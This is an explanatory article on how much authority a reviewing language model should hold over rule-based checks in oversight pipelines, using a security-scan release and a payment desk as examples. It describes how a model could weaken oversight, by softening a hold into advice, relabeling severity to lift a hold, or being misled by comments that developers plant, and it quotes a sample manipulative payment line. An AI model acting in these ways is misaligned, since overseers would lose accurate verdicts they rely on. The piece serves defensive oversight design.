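# Dividing authority between rule-based checks and language model judgment in oversight pipelines

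## What rule-based checks and language models each do in an oversight pipeline

An oversight pipeline is a series of steps that examines something before anyone acts on it, such as code before a release, a payment before it leaves a bank, or an AI system's answer before it reaches a customer. Rule-based checks do much of the examining. These are programs that apply stated rules and give the same result for the same input, such as a test suite, a list of sanctioned names, or a scanner that matches known patterns of unsafe code. They tend to produce more output than people have time to read, so many teams add a reviewing model, which is a language model that interprets, ranks or writes up the results.

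Adding a language model to the pipeline raises the question of how much authority it has. A component's authority is the set of verdicts and fields it can change without anyone else's approval. A team may want the model only to explain what a scanner found, but whether it does only that depends on pipeline details that are easy to overlook.

### One release, from code to decision

For example, a company that scans each new version of its web application might run a security scanner on the code of version 4.2. The scanner compares the code with its rules, each of which describes one pattern of unsafe code. Every match becomes a finding, meaning one thing that a check reports about a case (in a bank, a finding might be a customer's name that matches a sanctions list). The scanner stores its results in a check record, a structured file with the verdict, the severity of each finding, the counts,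 the scope of the scan, the rule that applied and the evidence. Later steps act on the verdict, which can be pass, fail, hold, block, escalate or undecided. A reviewing model turns the record into a short report, which a release manager reads before deciding whether to ship.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) describes a working pipeline close to this one. Two scanners, CodeQL and Bandit, examine Python code that language models wrote. A program converts the output of both into one format (rule, weakness type, severity, line), merges duplicates and counts the remaining findings. After a round of repairs, code with no findings passes, code with fewer findings than the average before repair is rated partial, and all other code fails. A separate language model also inspects the code, and its findings guide the repairs but don't count toward the verdict.

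The record and summary below are invented, with fields of the same sort.

| Field | Check record | Summary for the release manager |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | 3 findings: 1 high, 2 medium | "The scan of version 4.2 turned up three issues, most of them moderate." |
| Finding 1 | High. Command injection, export.py, line 88. Evidence: a file name from the upload form reaches a system command | "The main one is a possible command injection in the export feature, which only signed-in staff can reach." |
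| Findings 2 and 3 | Medium. Password in a test file; unchecked file path | "The others concern a test password and a file path." |
| Scope | 412 of 438 files; the scanner could not read 26 | |
| Verdict | Hold. Rule: any high-severity finding | "The team should plan a fix for the export feature." |

The summary contains no plain falsehood. It also contains no hold, and a manager who reads nothing else would probably ship.

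The scanner can be wrong about version 4.2 in either direction. If the file name in line 88 can never carry an attacker's text, the finding is a false alarm. If the scan had come back clean while one of the 26 unread files held an exploitable flaw, the release would be a miss, a bad case that leaves the pipeline without an alarm. Those unread files also show why "undecided" has to be a separate verdict. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, has a similar requirement for every design it lists: a failed call to the model, a reply in the wrong format, an unclear judgement and a logical "unknown" must remain four different results. Otherwise a check that never ran can be mistaken for one that found nothing.

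### What repeatability guarantees

Rules are useful because they apply the same test every time. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with BugStone-E2E, a system that turns the public history of security fixes into rules and lists every place in a program that matches one. It uses simple fixed tests to discard matches that look harmless, then passes the rest to a language model. In ten scans of one old version of Pillow, a Python imaging library, the rule stages found the same 30,594 matches each time, discarded the same 21,584 and, after merging duplicates, passed the same 8,115 candidates to the model.

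This consistency lets an auditor rerun the check and compare the outcome with the stored verdict. A developer who disputes a finding can look up the rule and the line. When the result changes from one release to the next, the cause is a change in the code or the rules, not chance.

Rule stages can give the same result on every run and still be wrong. Researchers and maintainers later disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities in that version of Pillow, and Wu and colleagues found that the rule stages had passed five of them to the model. Fourteen never became candidates, eight of them because the collection had no rule for that type of weakness, and the filter removed the other two. Repeating the run would have missed the same sixteen.

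Some flaws do not fit the format of a rule in the first place. In wolfSSL, an encryption library, one known flaw consisted in reusing a number that has to be fresh for each encryption. The fault spans a sequence of operations, so a rule that looks for a dangerous call at one spot cannot express it. (None of the systems that Wu and colleagues compared found it, including three that did not use their rules.)

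A rule can also consistently measure the wrong thing. Surikov's verdict depends on the number of findings, not their severity. A single remaining finding is therefore rated "partial" if the average before repair was above one and "fail" if it was below one, whether the finding is trivial or grave.

The repeatability of rule-based checks should also be tested. *An Extensive Empirical Study of Nondeterministic Behavior in Static Analysis Tools* (Miao, Mordahl and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve popular open-source code analysis tools and found nondeterministic behaviour in eight. Most of the cases already on file with the tools' developers came from concurrency, faulty analysis logic or code that assumed an order in unordered data. A check that runs on fixed rules may also have been written by a language model. In BugStone-E2E, an AI agent can write the filters, using patterns that the model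 judged harmless in earlier cases. If that judgement was mistaken, the filter will reproduce the mistake on every scan.

### What the model adds, and what it lacks

A rule covers the cases its author foresaw, while language models are useful where the input is free text or the answer depends on what surrounds a match. In OpenSSH, a widely used program for secure remote login, about 635 places in one block of machine-generated code matched a rule about writing to memory. BugStone-E2E's model correctly dismissed all of them because the generated code keeps every write within bounds. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes the same division for mathematical statements written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Fixed checkers catch mechanical slips using few resources, but they cannot assess whether a formal statement captures what the mathematician meant. Models can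 reason about meaning, though a person still has to verify the result.

The remark in the example that only signed-in staff can reach the export feature is one such contribution. The scanner has no field for this information, which matters to the decision if true.

Models also find problems that nobody wrote a rule for. Wu and colleagues tested their system, BugStone-E2E, on 64 vulnerabilities in wolfSSL that became public after the version they scanned. It found 35 of them across two models. Three other systems, which let language models explore the code more freely, together found eight that it had missed, and none of the four systems found the remaining 21.

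The drawback is that the model's verdicts are less repeatable. In ten runs on the same 8,115 Pillow candidates, the model reported between 125 and 147 findings per run, but the findings themselves varied. The runs together flagged 243 distinct locations, of which only 56 appeared in every run and 55 in just one. The model gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 93.1% of candidates, but that figure mostly reflects easy, harmless cases. Disagreement was concentrated in the borderline cases, where a team most needs judgement. Verdicts also tended to flip together for candidates that the model had examined in the same batch, so whether it flagged a candidate depended partly on the others in that batch.

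These figures come from GPT-5 mini, a small model. Wu and colleagues ran the larger models only once each, so their repeatability is unknown. The choice of model also made a large difference. From the same candidates, GPT-5.5 reported 127 findings and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 8. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that none of its models gave consistent results across three identical runs, although Gemini came close.

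Setting a language model's temperature, the parameter that controls randomness in its choice of words, to zero can make its judgements more consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), this cut the rate at which repeated judgements flipped from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Both models are now old. The remaining flips probably come from features of the serving system that users cannot switch off, such as small rounding differences and the way a provider batches requests.

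Models can also give incomplete answers. Handschuh and colleagues asked ten questions about a portfolio of 100 agreements. A model working alone at a low effort setting got single decisions right but got none of six exhaustive lists exactly right. When the model only extracted facts from the agreements, and rules compiled the lists, all ten answers were correct.

When the scanner holds version 4.2, the record identifies the rule that produced the hold. A reviewing model can also give a reason, often a more readable one, but nothing guarantees that the stated reason produced the answer. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, cite earlier research in which a model's written reasoning did not reflect what determined its verdict. They also point to correct verdicts about vulnerabilities that came with fabricated or unverifiable reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part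 III* (2026) argues that people can inspect an analyser's output independently of the model, while a model's explanation of why there is no bug gives no comparable evidence.

The model's explanation is still useful as a claim to check. A developer can find out in a minute whether the export feature requires a login. But nobody can infer from a sound explanation today that the model will apply the same reasoning to version 4.3.

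### Five places where a model can alter the outcome

A model can change what happens to version 4.2 through the check's inputs, the verdict, the severity, the order in which people read the findings, and the wording of the report.

A model can control what a scanner checks without changing how the scanner works, so this control is easy to miss. The model may choose which files to scan, write the filters, or edit the code. In Surikov's pipeline, a model repairs the code and the scanners then run again. Depending on the model and set-up, 15% to 22% of repairs introduced at least one new type of finding. Findings still fell by 42% on average, and by 57% when the model also received the scanners' findings. Because the same scanners were used to guide those repairs and measure the result, some of the extra reduction may come from code that no longer matches the rules but is no safer.

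Most designers think first of authority over the verdict. A model tightens a verdict when it replaces it with a more cautious one, such as a hold instead of a pass. It clears an alarm when it dismisses one raised by a rule-based check. How much of either to allow depends on how harmful the errors are and who can catch them. But a designer can grant authority over the verdict without meaning to. Handschuh and colleagues call a check that runs but whose result nothing uses a "Decorative Check". If the company's deployment script reads the model's recommendation and ignores the scanner's hold, the scanner has no authority, however strict its rules. Code between the components can take authority too. In one system that Handschuh and colleagues inspected, a helper function recorded a "yes" whenever the judging model was unreachable. A designer can reliably find out which component decides by tracing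 which field the next step reads.

A model that can change a finding's severity can indirectly change the verdict. The company's rule holds any release with a high-severity finding, so the model can lift the hold by relabeling "high" as "medium", without editing the verdict field. Where the verdict depends on the number of findings, a model allowed to merge "duplicate" findings can change it by lowering the count.

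The order in which findings are reviewed matters when there is a backlog. Across 14 software projects, BugStone-E2E's model flagged 2,933 findings, and 808 of them had not yet been tested in a running program when Wu and colleagues reported their results. If a model had ranked those findings for testing, it would have determined which possible flaws waited. The order of material in a source can also affect how a model summarizes it. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) tested older models on interviews and product reviews, and about 6% of the summaries leaned markedly towards the beginning of the source. This bias alone puts a serious finding in the middle of a long record at some risk of being underplayed.

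### Why wording is a form of authority

A summary's wording can mislead the release manager even though it changes no field in the check record. The record for version 4.2 still contains a hold, but the summary presented it as advice to plan a fix and didn't mention the 26 unread files. As a result, the release manager, who ships the release, has never seen the hold. This is softening, one of several ways a summary can depart from its record.

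Even before language models, people with the formal power to act sometimes worked from evidence that others had condensed for them. Foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during its launch in 2003, and the orbiter broke up on re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs what managers heard in between. The engineers' damage briefing, already shortened to fit the schedule, took 40 minutes. The Mission Management Team, which made the decisions, covered it in a three-minute discussion. E-mails in which engineers set out the depth of their concern never reached the team. A longer briefing might have changed nothing, because the Board found much else at fault, including managers who had settled on their conclusion in advance.

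An experiment with 70 participants measured how a language model's summaries affect readers' decisions. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, people who read a model's summary of a product review said they would buy the product 84% of the time, against 52% for people who read the original. The university's announcement, UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, describes this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%. It also reports that the summaries changed the sentiment of the reviews in 26.5% of cases. Participants stated an intention in a low-stakes setting, and a release manager may read more warily than a shopper. Still, the direction of the effect is unsurprising, since people who read the summary had to rely on it.

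Access to the check record might make managers less susceptible to the wording of a summary. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which students faced choices worded as either gains or losses and could open cards with further information. Their decisions differed by 19 percentage points between the two wordings when they opened at most one card, but showed no clear difference when they opened more. However, the students chose how many cards to open, so those who read more may have been harder to sway from the start. A link from the summary to the check record takes little effort to add and is worth including, but it can help only managers who follow it.

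## Deciding which decisions the model may change

A reviewing model rarely needs the same authority over every decision in a pipeline. The company in the example could let a model choose which of two medium findings a developer reads first without letting it change the hold on version 4.2. It therefore makes sense to set the model's authority separately for each decision, at one of five levels.

| Level | What the model can do | Example from version 4.2 |
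|---|---|---|
| Word only | Write the text of the report and change nothing else | Explain what a command injection is |
| Propose | Suggest a change, which a person or a rule then accepts or refuses | Suggest that the finding in export.py is a false alarm |
| Tighten | Replace a verdict with a more cautious one | Turn a pass into a hold |
| Settle open cases | Decide, in either direction, what the rules left undecided | Declare one of the 26 unread files safe |
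| Clear | Dismiss an alarm that a rule raised | Dismiss the finding in export.py, which lifts the hold |

A team can mix these levels, for instance by letting the model clear trivial findings but only make proposals about serious ones. The safety of proposals depends on how carefully someone reviews them. If the release manager accepts every suggestion unread, the model can in effect clear alarms, even if it wasn't designed to.

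### Five questions about each decision

The designer starts by listing every decision in the pipeline. They can find most of them by going through the check record field by field and noting which later step reads each field. The others don't appear in the record, such as who chooses the files to scan, how the report orders the findings, and what the pipeline does when the model fails to answer.

The test for each decision is whether a rule can settle it, and often a rule can settle part of it. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check whether the disclosure went out in time by counting the business days between two dates. Deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement, and a program that only looked for a mention of a conflict would pass disclosures that nobody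 had assessed.

A model may not do this sorting reliably. Rhodes gave four models from three companies 832 single conditions and asked of each whether a fixed procedure could settle it. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, but they disagreed on 61% of the conditions drawn from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates US brokers. A designer could not solve this by picking the most cautious model, because which model was most cautious depended on the rules. GPT-4o wrongly called 1% of the judgement conditions in the regulations checkable, the lowest share of the four, but 71% of those in the rules of a deployed credit agent, the highest. The 71% rests on only 24 conditions, so its size is uncertain. Still, all four models made this error more often on the agent's rules than on the regulations, and a newer reasoning model made it on 92% of the agent's judgement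 conditions.

More detailed instructions brought the models into agreement on 71 of the disputed regulatory conditions, but the agreed answer was right only 57.7% of the time, while answering "checkable" every time would have scored 74.6%. These percentages are approximate because another model supplied the reference answers for the regulations. Rhodes studied agents that face thousands of outside rules, too many for anyone to sort every condition by hand. A company with one scanner has a few dozen decisions at most, and a person should sort them.

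The designer also has to know which error does more harm. In a payment example from Handschuh and colleagues, wrongly holding a payment delays it by a day, while releasing a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. Caution can also be dangerous, as when a system withholds an emergency call. If the two errors do about the same harm, there is little reason to favour either direction of authority, and the model's accuracy matters more.

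Whether the model may change a decision also depends on what evidence the change would need. For the finding in export.py, good evidence would be the file and line of the login check, plus a test showing that the server refuses a request without a login. A developer or a program can verify both. A model's statement that it is 95% confident is not evidence of this kind. If nobody can name evidence that would justify dismissing an alarm, the model should only propose the dismissal.

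Some changes are easier to undo than others. The company can lift a mistaken hold the next morning, but it can't recall data that an attacker copied after a mistaken release. Clearing an alarm tends to be harder to reverse than it looks, because the cleared finding drops out of the queue and nobody has a reason to look at it again. The decision becomes somewhat more reversible if the company keeps cleared findings in the record and has a person review a random sample of them.

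The last question is whether the monitored party writes the text that the model reads. The developers of version 4.2 write its code, comments and documentation, so a comment claiming that someone has already reviewed line 88 comes from the people under review. Rhodes describes a purely rule-based version of this problem. A credit agent must not mark a customer's consent as logged unless the customer gave it. The agent fills in the "consent logged" field, so a check that reads this field only compares the agent's account with itself, even though the check looks objective.

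Misleading text does more damage when the model can clear alarms, because fooling the model then lets through a bad case that the rule had caught. If the model can only tighten the rule's decisions, the pipeline does what the rule alone would have done.

### What tightening and clearing gain and lose

Doctors face a similar choice when they combine two tests for the same disease. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes two simple methods. "Believe the positive" counts a patient as ill if either test is positive, while "believe the negative" requires both to be positive. Letting a model make a rule's verdicts stricter works like believing the positive, and letting it clear the rule's alarms works like believing the negative.

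Suppose there are 10,000 cases, of which 100 are bad (B = 100) and 9,900 are fine (F = 9,900). The rule catches 90% of the bad cases (r = 0.90) and raises a false alarm on 10% of the fine ones (a = 0.10). The model catches 80% (m = 0.80) and raises a false alarm on 5% (e = 0.05). We assume for now that their errors are independent, so the model is no more likely to fail on a case because the rule failed on it.

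| Design | Bad cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | B × r = 90 | F × a = 990 |
| Model can only tighten | B × (r + (1 − r) × m) = 98 | F × (a + (1 − a) × e) ≈ 1,436 |
| Model can only clear | B × r × m = 72 | F × a × e ≈ 50 |
| Model can do both | B × m = 80 | F × e = 495 |

The formulas follow from which decisions the model can change. If it can only add flags, it affects only cases that the rule passed. It catches 80% of the 10 bad cases among them, which adds 8 catches, and wrongly flags 5% of the 8,910 fine cases, which adds about 446 false alarms. If the model can only clear flags, it affects only cases that the rule flagged. It wrongly clears 20% of the 90 bad cases, losing 18, and correctly clears 95% of the 990 false alarms, removing about 941.

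Dividing one number by the other gives the break-even cost. Tightening buys 8 catches for 446 false alarms, so it pays if a miss costs more than about 56 false alarms:

(F × (1 − a) × e) ÷ (B × (1 − r) × m) = 445.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 56

Clearing saves 941 false alarms at the price of 18 misses, so it pays if a miss costs less than about 52 false alarms:

(F × a × (1 − e)) ÷ (B × r × (1 − m)) = 940.5 ÷ 18 ≈ 52

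Suppose a developer takes half an hour to deal with a false alarm. If a miss loses the company more than about 28 hours of work, the model should tighten the check by flagging cases the rule passed. If a miss loses less than about 26 hours, the model should clear cases the rule flagged. Between those figures, the company does best to leave the rule's verdict alone.

A model that can correct the scanner in both directions replaces the rule, because the model's judgment settles every case. With these rates, this design never has the lowest expected loss of the four, however heavily misses are weighted, even though it sounds like a reasonable compromise.

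The thresholds depend heavily on how rare bad cases are. If only 10 of the 10,000 cases were bad, tightening would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least about 562 times as harmful as a false alarm, and clearing only if a miss were at most about 527 times as harmful. A team that borrows a threshold from another pipeline without checking that the two pipelines have similar shares of bad cases could be wrong by a factor of ten.

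Clearing also costs less to run than tightening, because the model has to examine only the 1,080 cases that the rule flagged instead of the 8,920 that it passed. This probably explains some of the appeal of clearing, regardless of which error is worse.

### When the rule and the model make the same mistakes

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that the medical literature commonly assumes tests are independent because this simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers don't usually report how their tests depend on one another. A scanner and a reviewing model, however, are quite likely to share errors. Code that is hard to analyse is hard for both, and a model that reads only the scanner's findings has nothing to review when the scanner reports no findings.

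The correction is a covariance term, which measures how much more often the two checks agree than they would by chance. The notation of *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, has one such term for bad cases and one for fine cases, here called c and d. Tightening adds B × ((1 − r) × m − c) catches and F × ((1 − a) × e − d) false alarms. With clearing, the pipeline catches B × (r × m + c) bad cases and raises F × (a × e + d) false alarms.

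If the two checks agree at least as often as they would by chance, the rates above allow c to range from 0 to 0.08 and d from 0 to 0.045. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses the midpoint of each range to represent moderate dependence, which gives c = 0.04 and d = 0.0225.

| Cases on which errors are shared | Tighten: caught / false alarms | Clear: caught / false alarms | Tightening pays if a miss costs more than | Clearing pays if a miss costs less than |
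|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 / 1,436 | 72 / 50 | 56 false alarms | 52 false alarms |
| Bad cases | 94 / 1,436 | 76 / 50 | 111 | 67 |
| Fine cases | 98 / 1,213 | 72 / 272 | 28 | 40 |
| Both | 94 / 1,213 | 76 / 272 | 56 | 51 |

When the model and the rule miss the same bad cases, tightening catches fewer bad cases for the same number of false alarms, and its threshold doubles. Clearing becomes safer, because the model is more likely to recognise the bad cases that the rule caught. At the extreme, c = 0.08, the rule has already caught every bad case that the model catches, so tightening only adds false alarms.

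When the rule and the model raise false alarms on the same harmless cases, letting the model add flags (tightening) creates fewer new false alarms, but letting it dismiss flags (clearing) removes fewer existing ones. If a miss is as bad as 28 to 40 false alarms, either design then beats the rule alone, and tightening is the better of the two when that number is above about 36.

The last row shows that shared errors on both kinds of case can halve the effect of tightening while barely changing the thresholds, so a team that looked only at the break-even figure would not notice the reduction.

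Fanshawe and colleagues show how far the independence assumption can mislead. They studied patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Ten of the patients had cancer, and the first test caught nine (90%). Two tests with independent errors would be expected to catch 99%, but the second test missed the same cancer as the first. It also added 48 false positives among the 1,299 patients without cancer. Ten cancers are too few to establish the real rate, and running an identical test twice is an extreme case, but asking a reviewing model to look again at a scanner's own output isn't very different.

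The team needs to know how the model performs on the cases where its authority would matter. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that positive dependence lowers a second test's catch rate among cases that came back negative on the first. For a model that can only tighten, the team should therefore measure the catch rate on bad cases that the scanner passed, not the overall rate of 80%. The example has only 10 such cases, so the team would probably have to plant flaws that it knows the scanner misses. For a model that can clear flags, the team should measure how often it dismisses bad cases that the scanner flagged, which is easier because the flagged cases are already on file.

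### A rule that runs on the model's answers

A verdict can come from a fixed rule and still depend on a model's judgement. Suppose the company refines its rule so that it holds only releases with a high-severity finding that outsiders can reach. The scanner reports severity but not reachability, so a model reads the code and fills in that field. The rule always gives the same verdict for the same fields and leaves a record. But if the model wrongly enters "staff only", version 4.2 passes. The model can therefore clear a high-severity finding, even though nobody decided to give it that authority.

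Handschuh and colleagues call the arrangement "Model as Sensor" and also require the model to back each fact with a verbatim quotation. A program checks that the quotation occurs in the source, and a rule accepts or rejects the fact. This stops invented quotations but not misreadings. Their sample contract names Beta GmbH as the provider and Acme AG as the customer. A model that reported Beta GmbH as the customer, with the genuine quotation "Beta GmbH (the Provider)", would satisfy their sample acceptance rule, which checks that the quotation exists and that a contract can name a customer. They acknowledge that a plausible wrong value gets through and needs a second reader, either a person or a cross-check.

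Asking the model several times may not help either. Rhodes repeated each extraction five times and tested whether unstable answers identified the conditions that require judgement. They did no better than chance on the 20 conditions tested. For example, one field recorded whether an agent had given restructuring advice. Deciding what counts as advice requires judgement, but the model gave the same answer each time.

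A better remedy is to take the input from a source the monitored agent doesn't control. Rhodes proposes a procedure that accepts a check only if it reads fields that the surrounding infrastructure produces and the agent can't write, and if its result changes when those fields change but not when the record is reworded. The procedure rejected five of the seven judgement conditions that all four models had wrongly called checkable. It was also much stricter about the other conditions, and replaced only 27% of model calls with fixed checks, compared with 56% when the models' unanimous opinion was enough.

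For version 4.2, a test request sent without a login could fill the reachability field. When only a model can fill that field, the authority table should list the rule's verdict as partly the model's.

### The case for rules first, and the case against

Many designers run the rule-based checks first and don't let the model approve anything those checks reject. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which concerns agents that revise themselves, makes this its central recommendation. In its design, a model judges what fixed checks can't, such as whether a change to the agent teaches it to reason or merely adds a memorised case.

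Handschuh and colleagues turn the idea into five invariants, which they want every combination of model and rules to keep:

1. Anything the model writes is data. The pipeline doesn't run a rule, query or program from a model until a check has admitted it.
2. The pipeline stores every model answer with its date, prompt, model and inputs, so that an auditor can replay the run.
3. Rules decide whether a statement counts, which step comes next and when a task is complete.
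4. Statements gain acceptance through evidence that the rules can check. The pipeline stores the model's confidence as a number and gives it no further weight.
5. The pipeline labels failed calls, malformed replies, unclear judgements and logical unknowns separately.

Taken strictly, the third and fourth invariants forbid a model from clearing an alarm based only on its own assertion. The model can still supply evidence that a rule uses to clear the alarm, so in practice the designer must write down what that evidence is.

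The measurements behind these recommendations show the clearest advantage for rules in long procedures. Handschuh and colleagues tested invented intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions. When rules determined each question and the decision, and models only phrased questions and judged single answers, all 770 runs ended correctly. A model that applied the same rules by itself got 39 of 60 runs right with 64 questions and 31 of 60 with 96. Of its 50 errors, 45 were on the unsafe side.

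The main argument against putting rules first is that their misses can outweigh anything the model does afterwards. Most of the known Pillow flaws that BugStone-E2E missed never reached its model. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) reports that a name-matching program for bank screening missed 31% of the sanctioned people whose Arabic-origin names were given in Turkish spelling. If the model sees only what the rules flag, it cannot recover such cases, however good it is. This supports showing the model some unflagged cases, which is compatible with not letting it overrule a rule's alarm.

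Adding rules can also make a capable model less accurate. In simulated calls to a medical triage line, Handschuh and colleagues found that a model alone was right in 274 of 280 runs and their first hybrid in only 243. They used the stored verdicts and reasons to find a single fault in how one model judged the callers' answers. After they corrected it, the hybrid was right in 278 of 280 runs, and in 199 of 200 with new callers. The stored record counts in favour of the design, but a team that had not compared the hybrid with the model alone would have deployed the worse system.

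### When a model alone is enough

Some pipelines don't need the combination at all. Handschuh and colleagues report four situations in which a model alone did as well or better:

- With few rules to apply, a reasoning model kept up. In interviews of up to 48 questions it was right in at least 58 of 60 runs, against 60 of 60 for the hybrid.
- On a clean set of five documents, a strong model decided all 12 runs correctly. It cost 0.28 cents instead of 0.72 and took a third of the time.
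- Cost by itself was no reason to build a hybrid. Once they counted the provider's discount for repeated input, the two designs cost about the same at 64 and 96 questions.
- A small open model with 8 billion parameters did better without the rules, extracting 60% of values correctly against 45%. It often failed to quote its source exactly, so the strict quotation rule threw away correct answers.

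They recommend a hybrid when the decision needs an audit trail, some actions must never happen, the answer is a complete list or a total over many items, the procedure is long, a weaker model has to do the work, or someone must test rule changes before they take effect. Most oversight pipelines meet at least one of these conditions, usually the need for an audit trail. The figures come largely from invented cases, one family of models and the team's own rule engine, so the break-even point of about 64 questions is unlikely to hold elsewhere. Measuring the model alone before building anything around it should transfer better.

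### What EU law requires of automated decisions

In some fields, the law partly determines which decisions a model may change. The European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation applies to banks and other covered businesses from 10 July 2027, though two categories of business have two more years. Article 76(5) permits covered businesses to adopt decisions resulting from automated processes or AI systems, on three conditions.

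The systems may process only data that the business obtained through its customer checks under the same regulation. The regulation requires "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to start, refuse or maintain a business relationship, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, and to increase or decrease the extent of the checks on a customer. This intervention is meant to ensure that the decisions are accurate and appropriate. The customer must also be able to obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where the decision concerns a report of suspicious activity to the authorities.

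This text covers automated processes of every kind, so a bank can't avoid the requirement by replacing the model with a fixed rule. It also covers decisions to accept or refuse a customer and to increase or reduce checks. These decisions therefore need a person behind them whether the model can clear alarms or only tighten verdicts.

Article 76(5) doesn't define a meaningful intervention. Since the stated purpose is accuracy, it is doubtful that an analyst's approval of a model's summary would count if the analyst had no access to the check record. The duty to explain is another reason to keep the rule and its evidence on file, because the reason a model gives may not be what produced its answer. Under Article 75(4), banks that share information through formal partnerships may share AI-generated information only if the process had adequate human oversight.

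### The authority table for version 4.2

No such law governs the company's web application, so the answers to the five questions determine which decisions the model may change. The table below assumes that a missed high-severity flaw is far worse than 56 false alarms, and that a developer can deal with a false alarm in about half an hour.

On those assumptions, the model has the authority to tighten the decision, and it receives the source code as well as the findings so that it has a chance of catching what the scanner missed. It can propose lifting the hold but can't lift it itself. The claim that only staff can reach the export feature might be right, but it rests on code the developers wrote, and a wrong release is hard to undo.

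The model may clear only one alarm, the one about the test password. The test file never ships, a mistake would require little more than a password change, and a program can first confirm that the same password appears nowhere in the live system's settings. Clearing the alarm also doesn't release the hold, which depends only on high-severity findings. Where the rules leave a decision open, the model decides only the order of findings with equal severity, and a person can re-sort the list at any time.

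| Decision | Can a rule settle it? | Costlier error | Evidence a change needs | Can the team undo it? | Do developers write the text? | Model's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which files to scan | Yes, from the full file list | Skipping a file | Security lead's approval | Not after release | Yes | Word only |
| Pass for a release with no high-severity finding | Only for known patterns | Wrong pass | File and line of the suspected flaw | Yes, a person can lift a hold | Yes | Tighten |
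| Hold because of export.py | Yes, from the severity field | Lifting the hold wrongly | Refused request without a login, and a person's approval | Not after release | Yes | Propose |
| Severity of a finding | Yes, for known patterns | Rating it too low | Description of how an attacker would reach it | Not after release | Yes | Tighten; propose any lower rating |
| The 26 unread files | No, the scanner can only mark them undecided | Wrong pass | Successful rescan or a person's review | Not after release | Yes | Propose |
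| Merging duplicate findings | Yes, if rule, file and line match | Merging two separate flaws | None; the rule decides | Yes, from the record | No | Word only |
| Order of findings with equal severity | No | Neither costs much | None | Yes | Partly | Settle open cases |
| Password in the test file | Partly | Neither costs much | Search that finds the password nowhere in live settings | Yes, the finding stays on file | Yes | Clear |
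| What happens if the model gives no answer | Yes | Counting silence as agreement | None; the rule decides | Not after release | No | None; the release waits for a person |
| Text of the report | Verdict, counts and scope only | Hiding the hold | Match with the check record | Not after the manager ships | Partly | Word only |

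## Letting the model only tighten a verdict

A company that lets its model tighten verdicts but not clear alarms needs a fixed way to combine the model's verdict with the scanner's. Handschuh and colleagues describe one, which they call a "Fail-Safe Union":

1. The designer lists the possible outcomes in order of caution, for example release, hold, block.
2. Each source gives its own verdict on the case.
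3. The most cautious of these verdicts becomes the outcome.
4. The pipeline records which source set it.

If release has rank 0, hold 1 and block 2, the outcome is the highest-ranked verdict from any source. Adding a number to a list can't lower its maximum, so adding a source can make the outcome stricter but never looser. In a majority vote, two lenient sources could outvote one justified warning.

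In their sample program for a payment desk, the rules block payments to blocked accounts, hold payments above 5,000 and release the rest, while the model reads only the purpose line. One sample payment, for 8,400, has a purpose line urging the clerk to pay today because "the CEO approved it by phone, do not call back". The rules hold this payment because it is above 5,000. If the sender had asked for 4,800, the rules would have released it, and only the model could have stopped it.

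Because the pipeline records whether a rule or the model set the outcome, the person who reviews a held payment knows whether to look at the amount or the wording. The team can also count how many false alarms each one causes.

The guarantee is only that the model can't loosen a verdict; it doesn't ensure that the model notices anything. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* uses the same one-way rule and still lists weaknesses of judging models that no fixed check resolves, such as misranking faults by severity.

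### The same rule in access control

Access-control systems, which decide who may open which file or record, have long used this rule under the name "deny-overrides". A single "Deny" prevails over any number of "Permits", according to *Combining algorithm*, a guide from the access-control software maker Axiomatics. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson list deny-overrides among the four standard ways of combining decisions in XACML, a standard language for such permissions (OASIS, *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0*, 2013). HL7's *CodeSystem* applies the rule to permissions for health data.

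XACML also has an "Indeterminate" decision for requests that the system could not evaluate. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms* explains that deny-overrides looks first for a Deny, then for an Indeterminate, and then for a Permit. A check that could not be completed therefore prevents a Permit. Under this rule, the 26 unread files in version 4.2 would rule out a pass even if the scanner had found nothing in the other 412.

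A similar rule, "permit unless deny", hides failed checks because it returns only Permit or Deny. It gives the same result as deny-overrides when every check returns a decision, but if one fails to return a decision and no other returns Deny, it permits the request. A team that tests its pipeline only with every check running would not see the difference.

Another standard method, "first-applicable", goes through the rules in order and stops at the first match. *Route Before Response* (2026) uses this method in a design for customer-service software. The model proposes an action, and the matching rule with the smallest priority number determines what happens to it. The model can't override the result. But the design depends on getting the order right, because a permissive rule that matches first overrides every stricter rule below it.

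### When the model gives no answer

Models don't always return a usable verdict. A request may time out, a reply may arrive in a format the program can't read, or the model may return "unclear" or a word outside the declared order. The designer has to choose an outcome for each case.

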